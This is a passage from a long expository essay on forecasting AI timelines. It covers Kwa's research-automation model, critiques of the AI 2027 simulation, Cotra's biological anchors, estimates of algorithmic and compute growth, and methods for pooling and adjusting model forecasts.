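S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it is rising. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

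In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each remaining one, and if AI does 99%, they can put in a hundred times as much. The term L/(1−f) represents this increase. The exponent α is small because research also needs computing power. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.5 times as productive.

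The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient. To keep improving it at the same percentage rate, companies need twice as much research if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1.

The second equation relates effective compute to the share of research tasks that AI can automate, and the parameter v determines how much effective compute must grow to raise that share. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from half of all research tasks to 99% of them, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which is about 1,000 at the low end and 240 million at the high end. Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold each year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold each year. At that constant rate, the low end would take less than three years and the high end seven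 and a half.

The full model also lets automation speed up research and assumes slower growth in computing power after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Only the speed of automation (v) and how quickly returns diminish (β) change the date much. Very slow automation or very rapidly diminishing returns alone would still usually give a date before 2036, and the median moves past 2036 only when both are present.

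Kwa assumed that AI never automates all of the research, that one task can't make up for another, and that progress never feeds on itself strongly enough to outrun the growth in people and computing power. These assumptions favour later dates, so the result suggests that dates in the early 2030s did not depend on the disputed time-horizon curve. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work, and most of the parameters were educated guesses taken from other models and from asking around, so the model could agree with others because they share the same guesses.

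Events since February have also tested the model. With parameters from the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI would be doing a little over half of research tasks by November 2026, which would speed up research by about 18% if α is 0.2. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 70% speed-up from METR's November report. To get that much from Kwa's first equation, AI would already have to be doing about 93% of the tasks. Unless METR's estimate is far too high, either automation has gone much faster than Kwa expected or the equation understates how much automation speeds up research.

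### A curve that largely fixes its own answer

The most detailed attack on any of these models came in June 2025, when a computational physicist went through the code behind *AI 2027*. The simulation gave a little under half of its weight to a curve with d = 0.9, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, infinitely many doublings take only

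T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

The forecasters set T at four and a half months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, or sooner if AI speeds up research. The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder would need. A forecast that started from a nanosecond and required a trillion years would therefore give nearly the same date. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

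The physicist also fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points, and both fitted almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. So few data points can't determine the shape of a model with many more parameters.

Running the simulation backwards also implied, oddly, that AI tools had slowed AI research in 2022 to about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without them. But one of the forecasters had separately estimated that such tools had sped research up slightly.

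The team accepted some of this criticism and paid the critic $500. The backwards result came from a bug. The code interpolated the speed-up itself between 1.1 and 8.5, when it should have interpolated the excess over 1, as the later uplift model does. Halfway to a superhuman coder, this gave a speed-up of 3.1 where the team intended 1.9. Correcting the bug delayed the median by nine months. This and other corrections, including some from a second critic, moved the median for one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

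But the team defended the curve and said they should have given it more weight. METR's measure compares AI with people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an unlimited time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one year to two may be easier than going from one minute to two.

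The team replied to the nanosecond example that the time a doubling takes should depend on the AI's ability. An AI with a much shorter horizon should be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This removes the absurdity, since getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes on their curve would take about 160 years.

But the reply gives little evidence for d. The argument about infinite horizons shows at most that growth must speed up eventually, which could happen next year or only after AI can handle decade-long projects. For the next version of the model, one forecaster chose a median of 0.92 for d, partly by thinking about how hard coding projects of different lengths had felt. The team also defended the model more broadly, arguing that people have to make decisions about AI anyway and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That seems right, as long as readers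 can see which parts of the model are based on intuition.

### What to check before using a model

The team admitted that they had not run the *AI 2027* model backwards before publishing it, and that they would have found the bug if they had. Any forecaster can run a trend or a simulation backwards. A stricter test is to fit the model only to data up to a year such as 2023 and see how well it predicts the next three years. A poor fit needs an explanation, and even a good fit is not enough to justify the model, as the physicist's two curves show. This test doesn't really work for Kwa's model, which is mainly about what happens when AI does AI research, because AI did very little of that before 2025. In such cases the forecaster can still publish the model's predictions for the next year.

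It also helps to test the model with absurd inputs, as the reader with the nanoseconds did. Kwa's equations fail one such test, because they give infinitely fast progress when computing power is unlimited and the number of researchers is fixed. The AI Futures Project avoided that formula because it found the result implausible. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period that matters, so the two formulas give similar dates. A model that gives implausible results for extreme inputs can still be usable if the forecast doesn't involve inputs close to those extremes.

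Besides varying the parameters, forecasters should try another curve that fits the past about as well. If each doubling in the August 2026 uplift model takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last, the 21 months become 18 or 25, respectively. The same change to a trend that needs 15 doublings, with the first taking six months, turns 7.5 years into 4 or 16. The best argument for using uplift rather than time horizons, even though uplift is harder to measure, is that its threshold is only a few doublings away, so the shape of the curve affects the forecast less.

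A forecaster who uses a complicated model should also present a simple one. The three-number uplift model gives dates similar to those of the full AI Futures Model when both start from the same estimates of uplift, so most readers who want a date for an Automated Coder can check only the simple model. They need the full model for questions the simple one doesn't cover, such as how long superintelligence would take after an Automated Coder, or what would happen if companies had less computing power. If the two models' dates had differed by a decade, the forecaster would have had to find the assumption responsible before publishing either date.

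## Projecting computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Simulations with feedback need a projection of computing power, and so do forecasts based on how much of it the milestone requires. Both involve quantities that multiply every year, so a modest error in the growth rate soon produces a large error in the projection. If computing power grows fourfold a year and the forecaster assumes threefold, the projection is 25% too low after one year and too low by a factor of 18 after ten.

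### Four factors

The usual unit of computation is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Better algorithms get more out of each one. In a later model for Open Philanthropy, Davidson suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Effective compute, which counts this gain too, is the product of four factors:

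effective compute = spending on hardware × speed per dollar × length of the training run × algorithmic efficiency

The yearly growth factor for effective compute is the product of the growth factors of its components. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies yearly factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10 to be cautious. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes n / log₁₀ g years to grow by n orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

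Investors decide how much companies can spend on computing, chipmakers lower its price, and researchers improve the algorithms. A forecaster who projects only their combined effect can easily miss that one of these sources of growth is about to run out.

### The biological anchors report

Forecasters have long tried to predict AGI from the computing power of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, as the AI Futures Project recounts. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, made several guesses, and gave each a weight:

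| Guess at the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much as a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Enough to train a brain-sized AI on tasks that take seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, for tasks that take hours or days | 30% |
| The same, for tasks that take weeks to years | 15% |
| Enough to train an AI with about as much information in it as the human genome | 10% |
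| As much as all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these guesses was high enough.

The first guess is the easiest to reproduce. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. The evolutionary guess was many orders of magnitude higher, and nematode worms accounted for nearly all of the estimated computation.

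Cotra then projected how fast spending would rise, computing would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, and worked out when the largest training run would reach each amount. The weighted results gave a median of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, mostly because of further thinking and conversations rather than events in the world.

### Growth that was far too slow

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to explain why 2050 now looks too late. He relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which reran Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, with newer data from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander reports that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, because physical computing power grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. He writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow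 3.6-fold.

Alexander therefore uses 3.6 both for the actual growth in physical computing power and for the expected growth in effective compute, and the second use may be a slip. Crox's report gives different totals, about 12-fold against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in Cotra's report as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take:

| Source of the growth rates | At the assumed rate | At the later estimate |
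|---|---|---|
| Alexander (3.6 and 10.7) | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| Crox (2.5 and 12) | 30.2 years | 11.1 years |

Counting from 2020, the assumed rates give about 2042 and 2050. 2050 is closer to Cotra's median, but this is only a rough check because Cotra's growth rates changed over time. The later estimates both give 2031 or 2032.

Cotra researched algorithmic progress only lightly and assumed gains of about 30% a year. The main evidence was one study of six image-recognition systems. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can probably improve faster on a narrow test than on the much broader problem of building transformative AI.

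With everything else in Alexander's assumed 3.6 unchanged, using the study's 68% would have cut the 21.6 years to 18, and using the later estimate of 200% would have cut them to 13. Cotra's discount therefore caused some of the error, but relying on image recognition caused more.

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which by his figures accounts for about three quarters of the gap in growth, measured in orders of magnitude. By Crox's figures it accounts for only a little over half, because Davidson's model also had physical computing power roughly doubling each year when it was growing four- or fivefold.

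The new growth rates also explain only part of the change in Davidson's forecast. They moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which brought the date to about 2030. The cut had the larger effect, since it alone would have moved the date to 2032.

Crox got the lower requirement by estimating that the best AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so Crox could calculate how much more was needed. Crox calls the new growth rates uncontroversial but the 2.5% estimate more debatable, with little data behind it. Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030, but he doesn't mention that the correction also depends on the 2.5% estimate.

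### One bad number or a bad method

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound but that one badly estimated parameter ruined the result. AI did improve mainly through larger training runs, as Cotra expected. The strangest guesses about how much computing power would be needed hardly affected the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Using only the estimate for a brain-sized AI that learns tasks lasting hours or days gives nearly the same date.

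Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was flawed. He did not trust guesses based on brains and evolution, and he thought that averaging guesses about something nobody understands doesn't make them informative. He also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant.

Alexander replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026. The closest candidate is the *reasoning model*, introduced in 2024, which works through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. That is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year of growth at the faster rate, so it can't explain an error of two decades.

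The requirement is harder to defend. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander highlights in *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained very little information about the algorithms of 2020. Forecasters can test their own inputs the same way, by asking whether the evidence would have looked different if the true value had been different.

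Two other critics questioned the inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the report little more than an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, and warned readers to be wary of its algorithmic forecast too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices. This made the forecast overconfident. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic progress to range from 30% to 200% a year, the 21.6 years would have become a range of 13 to 21.6. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

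Cotra might also have adjusted other inputs if the first result had sounded absurdly early. Any model with this many uncertain inputs allows that, and the author may not notice doing it. Alexander doubts that it happened here, since Cotra had found hardly any other research on algorithmic progress to choose from.

The evidence supports Alexander's explanation well for the growth rates, which people have since measured. Nobody can yet confirm it for the computation AGI requires. He notes that the corrected model agrees with current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast, held by people who have seen many of the same trends.

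### How errors grow with time

Even a careful forecaster should expect large errors a decade ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast the errors grow when people extrapolate the falling cost of a technology. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock that later years don't undo.

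Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The average squared error, in units of the technology's yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks, which accumulate at a steady rate. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which throws the forecast off more the further ahead it extends. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. With ten years of data and a twenty-year forecast, the error in the trend contributes twice as much squared error as the shocks.

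Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For every possible past date, they estimated the trend from the previous five changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the results with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. The formula fitted well once they allowed for this.

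The solar panel data cover 33 yearly changes, with prices falling by about 10% a year. Applied in 2013, the method gives a median price for 2030 that is 5.5 times lower than the 2013 price, and about a two-thirds chance that the true price will be within a factor of 2.8 of that median. It also gives a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Ignoring the tendency of good and bad years to cluster would have reduced that chance to about 1%.

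Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, so a fast trend doesn't give a much more precise date. If effective compute behaves like the technologies in this sample, the projected date for a threshold ten years away on a ten-year-old trend has a typical error of four or five years in either direction. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies adds to this error, which reflects only uncertainty about growth.

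Checking a forecast with a second extrapolation method may add little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on trends over time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

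### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to project than the other factors because nobody can measure it directly. Researchers have to infer it from how much computation different AI systems needed to reach the same performance.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scored AI models on 38 tests, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

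score = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of models that the company Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b was rising by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score was therefore falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

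The answer depends heavily on k, and each family contained only four models. The three families separately gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. It found that methods shared across the industry made models 7.5 times as efficient over the period, or about 3.5 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier study of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, now takes 700 times less training than it did then.

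To find out which inventions produced the efficiency gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Their results, combined with published estimates for methods they had not tested, accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement by 2023. The study of 231 models had implied a 22,000-fold improvement.

They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending this pattern to the largest training runs of 2023 raised their estimate of the total improvement from all sources to 3,360 times. Inventions that help more at larger scales accounted for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

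The choice of estimate makes a difference of several years. This table shows how long it would take to gain twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute if physical computing power grew 3.6-fold each year:

| Evidence on algorithms | Improvement per year | Time for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2012–2023 | at most 1.5 times | 16 years or more |
| The same, extended to the largest training runs | 2.1 times | 14 years |
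| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | 12 years |
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 12 years |
| 809 language models, 2022–2025 | 3.5 times | 11 years |
| Combined scores on 38 tests | 6 times | 9 years |

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers with one further improvement that always halves the computation needed. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with the older design, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who quotes "63% a year" without naming the baseline could mislead people about how much better next year's algorithms will be.

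If gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, slower growth in computing power will also slow algorithmic progress. Suppose physical computing power has been growing fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, and growth in computing power then falls to twofold. Effective compute still grows sixfold a year if the algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but only about 3.5-fold if their improvement came entirely from increasing scale.

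The evidence for this is still thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results had to be extrapolated to vastly larger training runs. The experiments also leave out everything invented after 2023, including reasoning models.

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that computing power matters most for the leading models, explaining 80–90% of their performance. But they compare a mid-sized model from 2023 with GPT-4.5, one of the largest of early 2025, which used nearly 5,000 times as much computation. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would have grown only about 14-fold in that time. With 14-fold growth, computing power would account for a little under 60% of the combined gain from computing power and shared algorithms.

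### When the growth has to slow

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if this growth continues until 2030, companies could train models with roughly 3,000 times more computation than they use now.

Growing the largest training run 3,000-fold would probably exceed the physical limits. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the largest run that Epoch AI lists, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Fivefold growth a year would reach that limit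 in less than four years, and 3,000-fold growth would exceed it by a factor of more than seven.

Training runs are also growing faster than the supply of chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the total supply of computing power only 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. Starting at 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years.

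Money may run short even sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). At that rate, the company would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029. It might be able to afford that if AI were by then doing a large share of the world's work, but a forecaster who relies on this assumption should assign it a probability.

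Crox built a slowdown into the central scenario. Growth in physical computing power falls from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, as the cost of a leading company's data centres approaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Algorithmic progress slows from threefold to 2.25-fold, because companies may not be able to keep adding good researchers as quickly. These figures are guesses, but anyone who disagrees can change them and see how the projected date changes.

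AI may also speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress could keep accelerating even if researcher numbers and computing power stopped growing. Sustained acceleration requires a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency to raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, after accounting for both AI's help and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

They calculate that for AI research to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make it at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. Even a 9% gain speeds up research a good deal, but it isn't enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They published this in September 2026, before METR's November report on the acceleration at Anthropic.

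Growth rates from 2025 and 2026 already include some help from AI. To avoid counting that help twice, a forecaster who projects from these rates should add only the effect of further help.

### A projection that others can check

A forecaster should publish the growth rate of each input, a range for it, the date when it slows and the reason. The forecaster should also state how much extra help from AI the figures include. Here is an invented example from December 2026:

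| Input | Yearly growth, 2027–2028 | Yearly growth from 2029 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware for training | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | Few investors will fund trillion-dollar projects |
| Speed per dollar | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | None expected |
| Length of training runs | No growth | No growth | Longer runs would delay new products |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times (range 2–6) | 2 times (range 1.5–3) | Less growth in computing power for experiments |
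| Effective compute | 10.5 times | 3.6 times | |

The figures include AI's help only at its 2026 level. In 2029, people could compare each row with what happened, much as Hausfather and colleagues separated errors in climate models' emissions assumptions from errors in their physics.

If the milestone requires a million times more effective compute than the best AI of 2026, it would arrive in early 2036 under the central estimates. Without the slowdown, it would arrive in late 2032, and each year the slowdown is delayed moves the date about ten months earlier. Varying only the rate of algorithmic progress across its range gives dates from mid-2033 to late 2038. If further help from AI keeps algorithms improving threefold a year after 2028, the milestone would arrive in the spring of 2034.

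## Combining models and allowing for what they leave out

A milestone that needs a million times more effective compute would arrive in early 2036 if growth slows in 2029, and in late 2032 if it doesn't. A forecaster who doesn't know whether growth will slow needs one probability that accounts for both possibilities, and then has to consider that all of the models might be wrong.

### Three hypotheses about growth

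Suppose a technology has to become 1,000 times better than it was at the end of 2026 before anyone can use it, and a forecaster wants the probability that this happens by the end of 2040. It would have to improve by about 64% a year on average. The forecaster considers three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of success by 2040 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: it gets about twice as good each year | 0.4 | 90% | 36% |
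| Slow: it improves by about 40% a year | 0.4 | 15% | 6% |
| Stalled: it hardly improves | 0.2 | 1% | 0.2% |
| All three | 1.0 | | 42.2% |

The 42.2% comes from a *mixture*, a weighted average of the probability distributions from several models. Each model's weight is the probability that its hypothesis is true, so the weights must add up to 1.

The combined estimate of 42.2% depends mostly on the chance that growth is fast, which supplies 36 of the 42.2 points. No single hypothesis gives a probability near 42%. Moving 0.1 of the weight from slow growth to fast growth adds 7.5 points, while cutting the chance of success under stalled growth to zero removes only 0.2. The forecaster should therefore spend most of their time estimating how likely fast growth is.

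Averaging dates instead of probabilities would be misleading. Fast growth reaches the target around the end of 2036 and slow growth in about 2047. The average is 2042, which neither hypothesis favours. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that a mixture of forecasts can have several peaks even when each model gives a bell curve.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

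Forecasters can also combine odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% means odds of 4. *Geometric pooling* raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method of pooling as taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

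Suppose two equally weighted forecasts give 50% and 1%. Their average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 and 1/99, is √(1/99), or about 0.1, which is a probability of 9%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the average hardly changes, but the geometrically pooled probability drops to 3%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on combining predictions from AI models, notes that ordinary averaging tends to preserve disagreement, while geometric pooling usually gives a sharper result and is sensitive to probabilities near zero.

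The choice matters much less for moderate probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) begins with a meteorologist whose hurricane models give 10%, 25% and 70%. Their average is 35%, and their geometric pool is 31%.

The right method for combining forecasts depends on what they represent. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases and nobody knows which one applies. Their example is a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If each reading is equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is 55%.

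The three growth hypotheses are also alternative cases, so the mixture is the right method. Geometric pooling would give 32%. Cutting the chance of success under stalled growth from 1% to 0.01% would halve the pooled estimate to 16%, but would lower the mixture probability by only about 0.2 points.

Estimates of the same case based on different evidence have to be combined differently. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each sees independent evidence that raises the probability to 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%, while averaging the two estimates would still give 80%. Geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives the correct answer here if both people exaggerate by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their own evidence justifies 4 to 1, because the pooled odds are then also 16 to 1.

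Averaging forecasts of 30% and 80% gives 55%, geometric pooling gives 57%, and multiplying their odds gives 63%. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, the results of these methods always fall on the same side of 50%, so counting how often each method lands on the right side can't show which is best. The choice of method can still affect decisions. An official who will act only above 60% would act if the odds were multiplied, but not if either of the other methods were used.

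### Where the weights come from

Past accuracy is the best basis for weighting models that have made many forecasts of the same kind, but long-range models have not done so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a shorter record, a survey in which people predicted AI progress over one year. Scores from such surveys could help set weights, but AI systems' abilities tend to rise together, so one year may amount to little more than one trial.

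Elaborate weighting schemes can also give too much weight to models that fit past data by luck. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, simple averages often beat more sophisticated methods for this reason. A forecaster with little past data should probably start with equal weights and change them only for a reason they can write down.

Better evidence can justify giving one method more weight than another. In August 2026 each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters chose weights for three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons. They gave uplift the most weight because the level that would correspond to an Automated Coder was clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizons. This is a reason to weight uplift more heavily, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.7, so they had to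 choose the exact weight by judgment.

When weights are based on judgment, the forecaster should try other reasonable weights. If the weight on fast growth could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, with the weight on slow growth adjusted to keep the total the same, the chance of success by 2040 ranges from 35% to 50%. Reporting this range is more informative than giving the 42.2% estimate to a decimal place.

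Equal weights can also mislead, because the result depends on how the forecaster counts the models. The three growth hypotheses give 35% when weighted equally. If the forecaster adds two near copies of the fast-growth model and weights all five equally, the result rises to 57% without any new evidence. It is safer to group similar models, give each group a weight, and then divide that weight among its members.

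### When agreement means little

Models that nearly duplicate each other are easy to spot when they share a formula, but harder when their methods look different and they share data or authors.

Suppose a milestone had a 10% chance before anyone looked at the evidence, and two methods each raise it to 40%. If both rely on the same evidence, the combined estimate is still 40%. If their evidence is independent, each method multiplies the odds by 6, so together they raise the odds from 1/9 to 4, or 80%. Treating the methods as independent when they share the same evidence would therefore double the estimate from 40% to 80%.

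In August, Kokotajlo was impressed that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons "gave basically the same answer, independently". The AI Futures Project quotes this in its post as a reason for slightly more confidence. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would imply, so the methods could easily have disagreed. If the revenue threshold had implied 2035 and the uplift threshold 2028, he would have had to reconsider at least one of the guesses.

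But Kokotajlo made all the guesses. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in about 2028 may find a revenue figure, an uplift and a time horizon plausible partly because they fit that expectation. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before settling on uplift figures.

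All three methods also feed into the same simulation and differ only in how they set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They therefore use the same projections of computing power and staff, which the team had last updated in December 2025. An error in those projections would move all three dates in the same direction.

Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, on how fast uplift was growing, and took account of Greenblatt's private estimate of the current uplift. But Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. By November the team's estimate was 1.7, a value to which the model had also given a very low probability. Both the model and one of the people who had informed it had underestimated the uplift.

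The agreement in August was reasonable evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs about uplift, revenue and time horizons were consistent with each other, but weak evidence that they were true. A better test would have a different person choose the parameters for each method without seeing the others' results.

A standard formula shows how little overlapping methods add. If n methods have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then averaging the methods is as good as averaging

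n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, three methods are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.25.

Broader kinds of forecast overlap as well. Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and conclude that their shared movement towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. It does to some extent, because the approaches have different weaknesses. But the people who answer surveys and bet in markets use the same AI products and read the same forecasts, so part of the movement in all three approaches comes from the same news. Naam notes that several famous charts of AI progress use METR's time-horizon data, and argues that the tests behind such data favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. If Naam is right, all the forecasts that rely on these charts are too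 early, however closely they agree.

### Adjusting the model's answer

Few forecasters publish exactly what their model gives them. When the AI Futures Project introduced its model in December 2025, its forecasters explained that their overall views rested only partly on the model and partly on intuition. The earlier *AI 2027* forecast had also combined two models with a judgment-based adjustment for geopolitics and other outside influences, according to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The August 2026 post gives the adjustments in enough detail to compare them:

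| Forecaster and milestone | Model | Final judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, superhuman coder (earlier model) | Median December 2028 | Median 2030 | Unknown limitations and mistakes |
| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | The model seemed too confident |
| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% | The same |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Median about December 2027 | Median November 2027, with slightly more confidence | Agreement between methods, and the pace of progress compared with *AI 2027* |

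Lifland was glad to have lengthened the earlier forecast. Lifland lengthened the forecast again in August, but by less, because the new model had been tested more. Lifland also suspected that a shortage of good training data would slow progress in ways the model left out.

Halstead's figures are close to what a mixture would give. If the model gets a weight of seven eighths and the remaining eighth goes to a hypothesis in which no Automated Coder arrives before 2035, the 70% becomes 61% and the 90% becomes 79%. Writing the adjustment as a mixture makes it easier to challenge, because a critic can ask what would delay the milestone that long and whether such a delay deserves a one-in-eight chance.

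An adjustment for what a model leaves out is honest when the forecaster explains what is missing, which way it should move the estimate and why, and by how much. Deciding the size before seeing the model's result also helps. Otherwise the forecaster may be tempted to make a large correction when the date looks absurd and none when it looks right, so that every model's estimate ends up matching what the forecaster already believed.

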